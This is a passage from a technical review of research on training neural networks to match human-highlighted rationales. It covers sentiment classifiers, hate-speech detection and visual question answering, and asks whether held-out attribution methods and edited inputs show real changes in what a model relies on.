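The bound $b$ is close to the lowest explanation loss that training on the explanation alone reached. The team used Lagrangian relaxation, which minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda(\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}} - b)$ and adjusts $\lambda$ during training. While the explanation loss exceeds the bound, $\lambda$ rises, so better classification can't make up for a poor match to the human highlights. For each network, the team kept the saved version with the lowest classification loss among those whose explanation loss came within 10% of the bound on validation data.

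| Training | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Gradient times input | ALTI | DecompX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No guidance | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 |
| Attention constrained | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 56.8 |
| Rollout constrained | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 |
| Gradient times input constrained | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 64.8 |
| Rollout loss alone | 81.1 | 89.4 | 72.9 | 88.2 | 83.3 |

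Constraining attention still left DecompX's score unchanged at 56.8, but constraining rollout raised it to 81.3 and raised every other method's score too. The layer-by-layer scores changed throughout the network. This is the study's clearest case of a constraint on one method affecting methods outside the loss.

Ferreira and colleagues explain the difference through the gradient that training follows. Rollout at layer $l$ depends on that layer's vectors and on the rollout $a_{l-1}$ of the layer below, so its derivative contains the term

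$$\frac{\partial a_l}{\partial a_{l-1}}\,\frac{\partial a_{l-1}}{\partial \theta},$$

which contains a similar term for the next layer down, and so on to the first layer. Top-layer attention has no such term. Its loss can still alter the lower layers, because the last layer's weights depend on the vectors it receives, but it puts no demand on the lower layers' own attention. In the example with "superb" and "plot", the rollout loss would stay high until the lower layer stopped exchanging the two words' information.

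Rollout includes the top-layer attention weights, which explains some of its change. ALTI combines layers in a similar way, so high scores from both are unsurprising. DecompX also uses the attention weights, but it includes much that rollout leaves out. Gradient times input is less directly tied to the attention weights, and it rose by 17 points. Together, the DecompX and gradient times input results are good evidence that information from the highlighted words now dominates the final vector.

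The results for gradient times input are weaker. Constraining it raised DecompX's score by 7 points and the score of the classifier-only version of DecompX from 58.5 to 61.3. Covering the whole model is evidently not enough for strong transfer, and the contrast between single-layer and whole-model guidance comes largely from the rollout results.

Transfer was also weaker outside the training domain. On the 50 Yelp reviews, constraining rollout raised DecompX from 60.3 to 67.9, about a third of the gain on SST-2. On Movies, where the reviews were too long for DecompX and ALTI, gradient times input rose from 58.1 to 59.3.

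### The cost in accuracy

The table gives F1 in per cent, averaged over the two labels, with standard deviations over the 15 seeds.

| Training | SST-2 test | Movies | Yelp | IMDB | Amazon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No guidance | 94.4 ± 0.5 | 91.0 ± 4.4 | 94.4 ± 1.0 | 91.2 ± 1.6 | 83.9 ± 0.9 |
| Joint, attention | 94.3 ± 0.7 | 93.1 ± 2.4 | 95.1 ± 0.4 | 91.9 ± 1.1 | 84.1 ± 0.6 |
| Joint, rollout | 94.1 ± 0.8 | 92.7 ± 2.7 | 94.8 ± 0.7 | 91.9 ± 1.0 | 84.2 ± 0.5 |
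| Joint, gradient times input | 94.1 ± 0.6 | 91.1 ± 3.4 | 94.7 ± 0.5 | 91.3 ± 1.4 | 84.3 ± 0.9 |
| Constrained, attention | 94.5 ± 0.5 | 90.6 ± 4.8 | 94.5 ± 1.3 | 90.7 ± 2.2 | 83.4 ± 1.1 |
| Constrained, rollout | 91.1 ± 0.8 | 89.6 ± 2.7 | 92.4 ± 0.8 | 89.2 ± 0.9 | 81.4 ± 0.8 |
| Constrained, gradient times input | 91.6 ± 1.5 | 75.8 ± 15.1 | 89.0 ± 6.2 | 83.4 ± 7.6 | 80.0 ± 2.6 |

The two constraints that changed the held-out scores also lowered F1 on every dataset. Constraining rollout lowered it by 1.4 to 2.5 points outside the training domain and by 3.3 points on SST-2 itself. Constraining gradient times input lowered it much more on Movies, but the standard deviation was 15 points, and some networks nearly failed while others did well. Only about one run in three lowered both losses, so the team trained extra networks to obtain 15 usable ones, and the figures in that row come from those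 successful runs.

Joint training had the opposite pattern. F1 outside the domain rose slightly, but the held-out scores hardly changed. The clearest case is joint rollout, which gained 1.7 points on Movies without a noticeable change in any attribution score, including its own. Constraining attention raised the guided score to 87.6 but lost the F1 gain. The plausibility scores did not track whatever helped these classifiers on unfamiliar text. Across seeds, too, neither plausibility nor F1 on SST-2 predicted which networks would do well on Movies.

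From this, Ferreira and colleagues infer that greater reliance on highlighted words doesn't seem to improve performance on unfamiliar text. I would accept the narrower claim that forcing an almost perfect match does harm. Their experiments on held-out attributions cover a weak penalty, which didn't change rollout, and a bound near the attainable minimum. A moderate bound might have shifted reliance without the same loss of accuracy. The target may also be poor because it assigns an equal share to every highlighted word, and in "the greatest family-oriented" film, "greatest" surely deserves more than "the".

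 Kamp and colleagues give exactly these three words as the highlights of one SST-2 passage.

### The earlier gains in ER-Test

The belief that highlights help on unfamiliar text comes in large part from *ER-Test* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022), which used the same architecture and training data. It compared six explanation losses for each of three guided methods, including top-layer attention and gradient times input. No combination significantly improved accuracy on SST-2, but many did on other datasets. With mean absolute error, the loss that Ferreira and colleagues later adopted, guiding attention raised accuracy on Movies from 89.8% to 96.2%, and guiding gradient times input raised it to 95.5%.

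These averages come from three seeds, and the standard deviation without guidance was 6.8 points, so the baseline is uncertain by about 4 points. With 15 seeds, the gains on Movies shrank from 6.3 points to 2.1 for attention and from 5.7 to 0.1 for gradient times input. Ferreira and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gain to fewer runs that generalise badly, a useful effect that could occur without the typical network using different words.

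*ER-Test* also found that highlights need not be specific to each passage. Joshi and colleagues highlighted every word in a general list of sentiment words, and networks trained with these highlights often did as well on other datasets as those trained with passage-level highlights.

Their contrast sets, which pair original IMDB reviews with copies that people edited to reverse their meaning, come closer to testing reliance. Without guidance, the network classified 88.4% of the originals and 85.1% of the edited reviews correctly. With guided attention, it classified 91.5% and 89.4% correctly. It got both the original and its edited copies right in 73.9% of cases without guidance and 81.3% with it.

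The rise in the last figure mostly reflects the guided network's higher accuracy on both original and edited reviews, so it isn't strong evidence that the network responds better to the edits. If mistakes on originals and edited copies were independent, the two accuracies alone would produce a rise from 75.2% to 81.8%. The edits also change whatever words are needed to reverse the meaning, highlighted or not. The results therefore show that guidance can improve behaviour, at least over three seeds, but not that the highlighted words are the reason.

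### No test of the guided networks by editing words

Ferreira and colleagues report a word-deletion test only for the network trained without guidance. They kept or removed the tokens that each attribution method ranked highest and recorded how the prediction changed. DecompX and ALTI did best, which supports using them as the held-out methods for an ordinary network. Ferreira and colleagues did not swap individual words, as Liu and Avci had done with identity words in the toxicity classifier.

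The conclusions about reliance therefore depend on held-out attributions remaining accurate after guidance. This assumption is reasonable for DecompX, which follows the computation closely, but it especially needs checking after constrained training. A direct check would replace the unhighlighted words and compare how much the output changes in models trained with and without the constraint.

Even if the attributions were accurate, a plausibility score would measure only where the network's evidence comes from, not how the network interprets it. A classifier that treats "not good" as praise may draw on both words and score perfectly. Similarly, the network trained on the rollout loss alone never learned to classify reviews, yet its DecompX score was 83.3, slightly above the constrained classifier's 81.3.

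The study covers one task and one pretrained model. Ferreira and colleagues expect other tasks to behave similarly, but *ER-Test*, by Joshi and colleagues, gives some reason for doubt. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, guiding gradient times input raised F1 on an unfamiliar dataset from 46.2% to 52.4%, a larger gain than guiding attention produced. Joshi and colleagues did not examine those networks with held-out attribution methods.

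### Guided attention in other language models

An earlier study of hate speech did include a held-out method. For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected 20,148 social media posts, asked people to highlight the words that made a post hateful or offensive, and trained networks so that their attention would match the highlights. They then explained the predictions with LIME as well as attention. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) lists the results. The table gives a plausibility score that summarises precision and recall over all thresholds, with a maximum of 1.

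| Network | Attention: unguided | Attention: guided | LIME: unguided | LIME: guided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recurrent network | 0.643 | 0.841 | 0.650 | 0.685 |
| BERT | 0.778 | 0.626 | 0.747 | 0.722 |

In the recurrent network, which reads a post word by word, LIME's score rose by less than a fifth as much as attention's. This is consistent with guidance slightly changing what the model relies on and changing the guided attention scores much more. In BERT, guidance lowered both scores, so the BERT results can't show whether a gain in attention's score transfers to LIME's.

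Eilertsen and colleagues guided one of BERT's 144 attention heads. Guidance raised that head's overlap score with the highlights from 0.019 to 0.539, while F1 for classification stayed close to that of ordinary BERT. Guiding any head in layers 6 to 11 worked about equally well. If training can make almost any of these heads match people's highlights without affecting the predictions, the match is poor evidence about how the network makes those predictions.

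The deletion test by Eilertsen and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Removing the words that the guided head ranked highest lowered the predicted class's probability by 0.417 on average, compared with 0.447 for the words that attention picked in ordinary BERT. The guided explanation matched human highlights far better, but the words it picked had no more effect on the output. The comparison is rough because the networks come from different studies. Eilertsen and colleagues did not run a held-out attribution method on the guided network.

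Later work has mostly examined only the attribution method being guided. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) reimplements this kind of guidance with several ways of representing disagreement among annotators, and again uses attention as the explanation. *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (Tchuente Mondjo, 2026) reports better detection and explanations, but it also adds a recurrent layer to compute the attention, so the effect of guidance can't be separated from that of the new layer.

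Kamp and colleagues tested how widely the accuracy gains hold. They guided last-layer attention in four pretrained models on 14 versions of six tasks, with three seeds each. Average F1 improved in 27 of the 56 combinations, about as many as expected by chance. The clearest gain was for BERT in recognising arguments about unfamiliar topics, where F1 rose by 14%. They suggest that guidance may have no effect when a model already uses the highlighted words, and may hurt performance when it removes shortcuts that work on the test data. Without held-out attributions or edited inputs, we can't distinguish these cases from one in which the network changed only its last layer's attention.

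Two recent approaches build edits into training. For text, Ghitu and colleagues replace known misleading words with others from a fixed list, instead of adding the continuous noise they use for images. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) trains a language model to report in writing whether a suggestion influenced its answer, using labels from counterfactual runs of the same model. One version reached a balanced accuracy of 0.88. The training labels record what the model responded to, unlike human highlights, which record what people think it should respond to.

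## Visual question answering and the random-highlight control

Ferreira and colleagues found that sentiment classifiers can improve on unfamiliar text without relying more on the highlighted words. Researchers working on visual question answering had already encountered this problem and controlled for it by repeating the training with meaningless highlights.

In visual question answering, a network receives a picture and a question about it and picks an answer from a fixed list. It can often do well without using the picture. If most bananas in the training questions are yellow, it can answer "yellow" whenever a question asks about the colour of bananas. This habit is called a language prior. It resembles a decoy, but the misleading feature is in the question, so no mask on the image can cover it. The VQA-CP dataset exposes the habit by making the common answers to each type of question differ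 between training and test. For example, the answer to "what sport" questions might mostly be "tennis" in training and "volleyball" in the test.

### How HINT ranks regions

In *Taking a HINT*, Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) guided a network called UpDn. An object detector first draws boxes around objects and other prominent regions and represents each region as a vector. UpDn uses the question to give each region an attention weight, takes the weighted average of the vectors, and combines it with the question to choose an answer.

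The highlights came from people who saw a blurred picture and sharpened parts of it until they could answer the question. They covered about 6% of the questions. A region's human score is $E_{\text{in}}/(E_{\text{in}}+E_{\text{out}})$, where the two terms are the average strength of the highlights inside and outside its box. The network's score for region $r$ is

$$\alpha_r = \sum_i \frac{\partial o}{\partial P^r_i},$$

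where $o$ is the output for the correct answer and $P^r$ is the region's vector. This adapts Grad-CAM's weights to regions, without multiplying by the activations. It measures the effect of raising every number in the vector by the same tiny amount, which is not much like removing the object. Positive and negative gradients within a vector can also cancel, as they can when Grad-CAM averages over cells.

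HINT compares only the order of the regions. Its loss adds up $|\alpha_{r'} - \alpha_r|$ over all pairs that the network and the people rank differently, and includes the usual task loss. Suppose people rank three regions A, B, C and the network scores them 1, 3 and 2. A is behind B by 2 and behind C by 1, so the ranking loss is 3. (The Grad-CAM reward that Friedrich and colleagues tried on decoy digits is a version of HINT without the ranking.)

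Applying the ranking loss to the gradient scores raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.5% to 46.7%. When Selvaraju and colleagues applied the same loss to the attention weights, accuracy stayed at 39.4%. They argue that later layers can ignore the image even when attention falls on the right region. When they masked one region at a time, the changes in output had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradient scores and only 0.10 with attention.

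Guiding the gradients also shifted attention, which was held out, and raised the overlap between the most attended region and human highlights from 0.57 to 0.63. This is partly due to the network's design. If $a_r$ is a region's attention weight and $g$ is the gradient with respect to the averaged vector, then the region's gradient score $\alpha_r$ contains the term $a_r\sum_i g_i$, so changing the attention weights is one way to reorder the gradient scores. A loss on $a_r$ alone does not constrain $g$ in this way, and $g$ can stay close to zero.

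### The same gains from meaningless highlights

Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that HINT makes a network right for the right reasons. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested this by changing the highlights. They either inverted the human scores, so that training favoured the regions people had found least relevant, or replaced the scores with random numbers, which were fixed throughout training or redrawn every epoch. They ran the same tests on self-critical reasoning (SCR), a related method by Wu and Mooney that penalises a network when an unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important one does.

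The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. VQA v2 is a standard dataset with similar answers in training and validation. The last row shows results for a training method that uses no highlights, explained below.

| Training | VQA-CP, training | VQA-CP, test | Test: yes/no questions | Test: "other" questions | VQA v2, validation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No guidance | 84.0 | 40.1 | 41.1 | 47.2 | 64.4 |
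| HINT, human highlights | 73.9 | 48.2 | 65.2 | 47.5 | 61.3 |
| HINT, inverted | 71.2 | 48.0 | 67.2 | 47.1 | 60.3 |
| HINT, fixed random | 72.0 | 48.1 | 66.9 | 46.9 | 59.5 |
| HINT, new random each epoch | 71.9 | 48.1 | 67.1 | 46.9 | 59.4 |
| SCR, human highlights | 75.9 | 49.1 | 70.3 | 48.0 | 61.3 |
| SCR, inverted | 75.7 | 49.2 | 73.4 | 46.4 | 59.1 |
| SCR, new random each epoch | 69.6 | 49.2 | 74.7 | 45.1 | 61.5 |
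| Target of zero for every answer | 78.0 | 48.9 | 69.8 | 47.8 | 62.6 |

HINT raised overall test accuracy by 8.1 points with human highlights and by 8.0 points with random highlights that changed every epoch, so the choice of highlighted regions made almost no difference.

Nearly all of the gain came from yes/no questions. "No" is the more common answer in the training set and "yes" in the test set, so the unguided network scored below chance on these questions. Anything that weakens its bias toward answering "no" will raise its score, whether or not it uses the image.

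The human highlights did have some effect, though. With SCR, using them instead of random highlights raised the score by 2.9 points on "other" questions, which have many possible answers, and lowered it by 4.4 points on yes/no questions. These differences cancel in the overall figures. With HINT, networks trained on different kinds of meaningless highlights got the same questions right and wrong in 94% to 97% of cases, but they matched the network trained on human highlights in only 90% to 92%.

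### Forgetting the language prior

Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to regularisation, meaning that the extra loss keeps the network from fitting its training data too closely. Accuracy on the VQA-CP training questions fell by 8 to 14 points. They think the extra loss weakened the networks' language prior, and that weakening it helps when the test answers differ from the training answers and hurts when they don't. Accuracy on VQA v2 did fall when they fine-tuned only on questions with highlights. Selvaraju and colleagues had reported a small rise on VQA v2, but they kept the task loss on all the training questions.

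To test the explanation, Shrestha and colleagues dropped the highlights and added a loss that pushes the predicted score of every answer, including the correct one, towards zero. With this loss applied to a fixed 1% of the training data, the model scored 48.9% on the test, about the same as with HINT and SCR.

This supports the view that the gain does not depend on highlights, but it leaves the mechanism unclear. If an answer's target is $y$ and both loss terms have equal weight, the total loss is smallest when the network predicts $y/2$. A network that reached this minimum would halve all its scores and give the same answers as before. The gain presumably depends on how a short fine-tuning disturbs the network on the way to this minimum.

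Better accuracy after training with an explanation loss is therefore not evidence that the network has learned to rely on the intended features. VQA-CP accuracy can improve because the network has started using the marked regions or merely because it has stopped relying on a shortcut. Training with random highlights helps to separate the two, because it keeps the form of the loss but removes the information about which regions matter.

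HINT barely made the network use the marked regions, even by its own measure, so the control does not show what would happen if a network did use them. The rank correlation between gradient scores and human scores on VQA-CP was 0.01 without guidance, 0.10 with human highlights and about 0.05 with random ones. Only 30% of HINT's correct answers had their highest gradient score on one of the three regions that people found most relevant. With 36 regions per picture, a random choice would achieve 8%. Shrestha and colleagues used no held-out attribution method and did not edit the pictures.

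The highlights may also have been poor. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) examines GQA, another dataset of questions about photographs. Researchers using GQA often mark a detected object as relevant if its box overlaps enough with the right location. This method marks 5.4 objects per question on average, but only 2.6 when the object's content must also match, so more than half of the marked objects are irrelevant. Such errors would narrow the gap between real and random highlights, though they don't explain why random ones help.

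### Four objectives in VisFIS

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, aim to show that real highlights can do more than random ones. They add four terms to the task loss. They hide a region by replacing every number in its vector with $-1$.

- **Sufficiency:** the network should give the correct answer when only the important regions remain.
- **Uncertainty:** when only the unimportant regions remain, it should spread its probability evenly over all answers.
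- **Invariance:** the attribution scores of unimportant regions should be zero.
- **Alignment:** the attribution scores should have a high cosine similarity with the human scores.

Only the invariance and alignment objectives constrain attributions. The sufficiency and uncertainty objectives train the network directly on edited inputs, so an improvement from the full method is not due to an explanation penalty alone.

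The guided method in the full version is the input gradient for the correct answer, summed over each region's vector as in HINT. Ying and colleagues also tried other guides, including a differentiable version of SHAP, but the plain gradient gave the best validation accuracy. For evaluation they used two held-out methods. "Keep-one-in" hides every region except one and records the output, while "leave-one-out" is occlusion applied to regions. They used the first on two datasets and the second on GQA, because these methods best identified the regions that affected the output.

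The three datasets differ in the quality of their highlights. CLEVR-XAI has computer-generated scenes of simple objects with exact masks, GQA has photographs with boxes around the relevant objects, and VQA-HAT has the human sharpening data. Each has an ordinary test set and a shifted one with a different mix of questions and answers. On VQA-HAT, the main results leave out yes/no and number questions, which removes the easiest way for a model to improve by forgetting a prior.

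### Real highlights against random ones

The table gives UpDn's accuracy in per cent on the ordinary and shifted test sets. "Random hiding" trains the network to answer correctly while a changing random set of regions is hidden, and uses no highlights.

| Training | CLEVR-XAI | CLEVR-XAI, shifted | GQA | GQA, shifted | VQA-HAT | VQA-HAT, shifted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No guidance | 71.4 | 36.8 | 51.8 | 31.8 | 37.5 | 28.8 |
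| Random hiding | 71.7 | 39.1 | 51.6 | 31.7 | 38.0 | 29.3 |
| HINT | 71.3 | 38.0 | 51.4 | 32.0 | 36.9 | 27.4 |
| VisFIS | 72.8 | 43.8 | 54.8 | 34.9 | 38.8 | 31.2 |
| VisFIS, random highlights | 69.7 | 33.3 | 49.8 | 29.9 | 37.2 | 27.5 |

VisFIS passes the control that HINT failed, because its gains vanish when the highlights are random. It also improves accuracy on the ordinary test sets, which should not happen if the model is only forgetting a language prior. The gains were smaller in LXMERT, a pretrained transformer. Its accuracy on the shifted CLEVR-XAI questions rose from 73.8% to 74.8% with VisFIS, but fell to 71.8% with random highlights.

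On the shifted CLEVR-XAI questions, VisFIS scores 10.5 points higher than it does with random highlights, 7.0 higher than the unguided network and 4.7 higher than random hiding. The first gap exaggerates the benefit of real highlights, because random highlights did worse than none. The last comparison is the fairest, since random hiding also gets the network used to missing regions.

In the appendix to *VisFIS*, Ying and colleagues tested which objectives need real highlights by randomising the highlights for one objective at a time and keeping the real ones for the other three. Accuracy on the shifted CLEVR-XAI questions fell from 43.8% to 36.7% with random highlights for sufficiency, to 39.6% for alignment and to 41.9% for uncertainty. With random highlights for invariance, accuracy was 44.2%, slightly higher than with real ones. Invariance is the objective most like the gradient penalty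 of Ross and colleagues, and any contribution it makes here does not seem to depend on which regions it penalises.

Why did random highlights help HINT but not VisFIS? Quintin Pope, in a review of this research on the Alignment Forum, conjectures that random highlights work by shrinking the network's input gradients, which makes its behaviour smoother. HINT's formula makes this plausible. If the ranking is random and changes every epoch, each pair of regions is in the wrong order half the time, so the expected ranking loss is

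$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{r<r'}|\alpha_r-\alpha_{r'}|.$$

The network can't learn a random order, but it can reduce this sum by making its gradient scores more equal or by shrinking them all. Dividing every score by ten cuts the loss to a tenth. Shrinking the gradients doesn't lower the loss in VisFIS, because the invariance term rescales the attributions first and cosine similarity ignores their overall size. This difference fits the conjecture but doesn't test it, since none of these studies reports gradient sizes. Shrestha and colleagues got the same gain from a loss that contains no gradients, so smaller gradients may be enough to produce the gain but can't be the only way to get it.

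### Keeping some regions and hiding others

Ying and colleagues tested the network's behaviour by editing its inputs in three ways. They showed it only the important regions and measured its accuracy. They showed it only the unimportant regions and measured its confidence in its answer, which should be low. They also added random sets of unimportant regions to the important ones and counted how often the answer stayed the same. The table gives the results on CLEVR-XAI in per cent. The plausibility score is the rank correlation between keep-one-in scores and human scores, multiplied by 100.

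| Training | Accuracy, important only | Confidence, unimportant only | Same answer after adding unimportant | Plausibility score | Accuracy, shifted test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No guidance | 48.8 | 55.2 | 77.9 | 28.8 | 36.8 |
| Random hiding | 73.6 | 60.9 | 92.6 | 17.3 | 39.1 |
| Invariance alone | 45.3 | 71.4 | 76.3 | 28.6 | 38.9 |
| Alignment alone | 61.2 | 64.2 | 79.5 | 37.2 | 41.6 |
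| Uncertainty alone | 10.8 | 4.2 | 86.6 | 8.6 | 38.3 |
| Sufficiency alone | 76.9 | 81.4 | 90.8 | 16.3 | 40.9 |
| All four (VisFIS) | 76.7 | 43.6 | 91.7 | 22.7 | 43.8 |

Alignment alone gives the best evidence that constraining one attribution method can change both another method and behaviour. In this row the guided method was expected gradients, the variant of integrated gradients that Rieger and colleagues also tested. The held-out plausibility score rose by 8 points, and accuracy with only the important regions rose by 12 points. Expected gradients here averaged slopes between the real input and the same $-1$ vectors that the tests use to hide regions, which may have helped. But the network also became more confident when shown only the unimportant regions, with confidence rising from 55.2% to 64.2%.

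Invariance alone produced the opposite pattern. Although it used keep-one-in scores for the correct answer as its guide, keep-one-in scores for the predicted answer became no more plausible, and unimportant regions changed the answer as often as before. Accuracy on the shifted test still rose by 2 points, again without the intended change in reliance.

VisFIS improved on the unguided network in all three behavioural tests, but random hiding accounts for much of that. Without any highlights, random hiding raised accuracy on the important regions from 48.8% to 73.6%, compared with 76.7% for VisFIS, and kept answers slightly more consistent. An ordinary network was not trained on vectors of $-1$, so its poor results partly reflect its reaction to unfamiliar inputs. Such reactions to hidden regions can badly distort a test. The network trained on uncertainty alone had evidently learned to be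 unsure whenever regions were hidden, so it was nearly useless even when the important ones remained. The clearest benefit of VisFIS over random hiding is its lower confidence when only unimportant regions are visible (43.6% against 60.9%), which its training directly rewarded.

Held-out plausibility fell from 28.8 to 22.7 under VisFIS, although accuracy rose. Judged by plausibility alone, the training would seem to have moved the network away from human reasons.

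### Plausible explanations and correct answers

Across the UpDn models trained on CLEVR-XAI, average plausibility was only weakly correlated with accuracy (0.14 ± 0.19). Ying and colleagues then analyzed about 4 million individual predictions, taking into account whether each explanation was faithful, meaning that it reflected what the network used. They measured faithfulness by keeping only the regions with the highest attributions, which should hardly lower the probability of the predicted answer, and by removing those regions, which should lower it a lot.

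Plausibility correlated with correct answers only when the explanation was also faithful. Among the most faithful explanations, the fitted chance of a correct answer rose from about 12.5% for the least plausible to about 90% for the most plausible. Among the least faithful, plausibility made essentially no difference. This makes sense because a map that doesn't reflect the network's computation can match human highlights by accident, while a faithful map that points to the wrong object reveals a real mistake by the network.

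Ying and colleagues caution that the relationship need not be causal, and their measures of faithfulness make it harder to interpret. If a network answers from the question alone, the probability of its answer stays the same whichever image regions remain, so any map passes the first test perfectly. Some of the faithful but implausible explanations may therefore come from cases where the network ignored the picture. The second test excludes these cases, but its top category requires the probability to fall by at least 0.4, so only fairly confident predictions can reach that category.

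The distinction between plausible and faithful maps matters in practice because people trust plausible ones. Selvaraju and colleagues also applied HINT to a captioning network and showed online workers its maps beside the ordinary network's maps for the same captions. The workers found the guided network more reasonable in 49.9% of comparisons and the ordinary one in 33.1%. Yet guidance had raised the caption quality score only from 0.90 to 0.92 for unfamiliar combinations of objects, and had lowered it from 1.06 to 1.04 on the standard captions.

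Even the behavioural tests did not help predict which networks would generalise. Ying and colleagues tried to predict accuracy on the shifted CLEVR-XAI questions from measurements on the ordinary ones. Ordinary accuracy alone gave a correlation of 0.86 on models left out of the fit, and adding the three behavioural tests gave 0.85. Ying and colleagues still consider the tested behaviours desirable in themselves, but they don't recommend using the tests to measure how well a network will generalise.

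## What held-out attributions and edited inputs can each show

When Ferreira and colleagues guided their classifier's top-layer attention, DecompX's scores did not change, and they concluded that the classifier still used the same words. Friedrich and colleagues reasoned similarly when LIME and Grad-CAM went on highlighting a decoy. Written out, the argument runs as follows:

1. If a model comes to rely less on a feature, any sound attribution method will give the feature a lower score.
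2. The held-out method is sound and independent of the guided method.
3. The held-out method's score for the feature did not fall.
4. Therefore the model relies on the feature as much as before, and the fall in the guided score is explanation-specific.

Step 3 is an observation, but steps 1 and 2 are assumptions, and both can fail.

### Would a real drop in reliance show?

Whether step 1 is true depends on what "sound" means. Sarpong and Commey point out that researchers test the faithfulness of attributions in several ways that are not equivalent. Some remove the highest-scoring features and measure how far the prediction drops. Others check whether the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Integrated gradients always passes the second test, but it can still credit a feature whose removal doesn't change the output, as it does for the saturation function. So reliance on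 a feature may drop by one standard while the scores from a method that is sound by another standard stay the same.

A method can also miss a real drop because its score was already zero and couldn't fall, as happened with LIME on the flower measurements. Rescaling a heatmap can hide a drop too.

The choice of test image also affects whether a map reveals a decoy. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that had learned to recognise sheep by a planted patch, and so mistook many sheep without the patch for cows. Grad-CAM's map of one such mistake did not reveal the patch, because the image did not contain it. In other networks, a map can still highlight the decoy's usual position when the decoy is absent. In an example from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a network learned that a white square in the corner meant "automobile". On images with the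 square, the brightest point fell inside it in 96% of saliency maps and 100% of Grad-CAM maps. On images without the square, the brightest point still fell in that corner in 56% of saliency maps and 92% of Grad-CAM maps.

### Do the maps distinguish reliance from its absence?

Researchers can test soundness by comparing networks that rely on a known feature with networks that don't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran this test on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted a tag, a striped pattern or a background blur in the training images of one class. To measure reliance, they added the signal to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the signal's class. They classed a network as relying on the signal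 if its predictions switched more than 85% of the time, and as not relying on any of the signals if they switched less than 10% of the time for all three.

They then compared each network's map of a tagged image with an ideal map that shows only the tag, using a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical pictures. One of the four methods, guided backpropagation, is a variant of the input gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network.

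| Method | Hands: relies on tag | Hands: ignores tag | Knees: relies on tag | Knees: ignores tag | Dogs: relies on tag | Dogs: ignores tag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

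A penalty that removed all reliance on the tag would turn a network of the first kind into one of the second kind. On the dog photographs, the similarity would then fall by at most 0.07, and for input gradients it would rise. An investigator who held out one of these methods could easily conclude that nothing had changed. The blur was even harder to detect, and no method detected it reliably. Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge whether networks were fit for use. SmoothGrad maps did not lead them to reject a network that relied on a planted signal, even when they knew which signals to look for.

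The similarity measure may be part of the problem. When Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues applied the same measure to artificial heatmaps in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), pure noise scored 0.965 and perfect heatmaps scored 1.000. As an alternative, they trained 100 networks to rely on a planted artefact and 100 networks without it, then trained a classifier to tell from a single heatmap which kind of network had produced it. On heatmaps from networks it had not seen, the classifier was right 80% of the time when the artefact was a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise over the whole image. Guessing would give 50%. When the test image contained the square, accuracy rose to about 91%. Heatmaps therefore contain information about whether a network relies on the artefact, though Cardozo and colleagues note that people often can't see it.

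A more recent test gave a worse result. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs. In one training set, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs. In another, it appeared on half of each. Networks trained on the first set learned to use the watermark, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it no longer predicted the label. Networks trained on the second set scored 0.89 whether or not it predicted the label. Yet five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and two forms of layer-wise relevance propagation, highlighted the watermark almost equally in both. Pixels under it received about twice the average attribution, and whether it had predicted the label in training explained only 2% to 3% of the variation in this ratio.

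Clark and colleagues then reversed the colour encoding, so that dark pixels had the high values. In the networks trained with watermarks, adding the watermark now lowered the attribution in that area for three of the five methods, including integrated gradients. This suggests that the size of the pixel values largely determines these scores. That is plausible for integrated gradients because it multiplies the average slope by the pixel's distance from the baseline.

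The two studies are compatible. Clark and colleagues averaged the absolute attribution over the watermark, which discards the signs and the pattern that Cardozo and colleagues' classifier could use. A map may contain evidence of reliance even if the amount of highlighting in one region reveals little. The wrong-reason score that Friedrich and colleagues used on the decoy digits measures that amount of highlighting. Clark and colleagues' comparison also doesn't isolate reliance, because a network trained with the watermark on half of each class may still respond to it, to subtract it from the picture underneath.

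Varying a model's reliance on a shortcut in steps is a finer test than comparing two extremes. *Hide and Seek* (2026) does this at 11 shortcut rates from 0% to 100%, with methods that score concepts instead of pixels. On two image datasets, the scores from its own method correlated with the accuracy gap caused by the shortcut at 0.85 and 0.82. None of the three variants of an older method tracked reliance consistently on both datasets.

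Soundness varies with the method, the feature and how the map is summarised. An unchanged held-out score is good evidence only if that score is known to be lower for networks of the same kind that ignore the decoy.

### Independence and the converse inference

An unchanged score supports a conclusion only if the method would have given a different score had reliance fallen. A method can meet this condition whether or not it shares computation with the guided method, so the independence that Step 2 also requires is hardly necessary.

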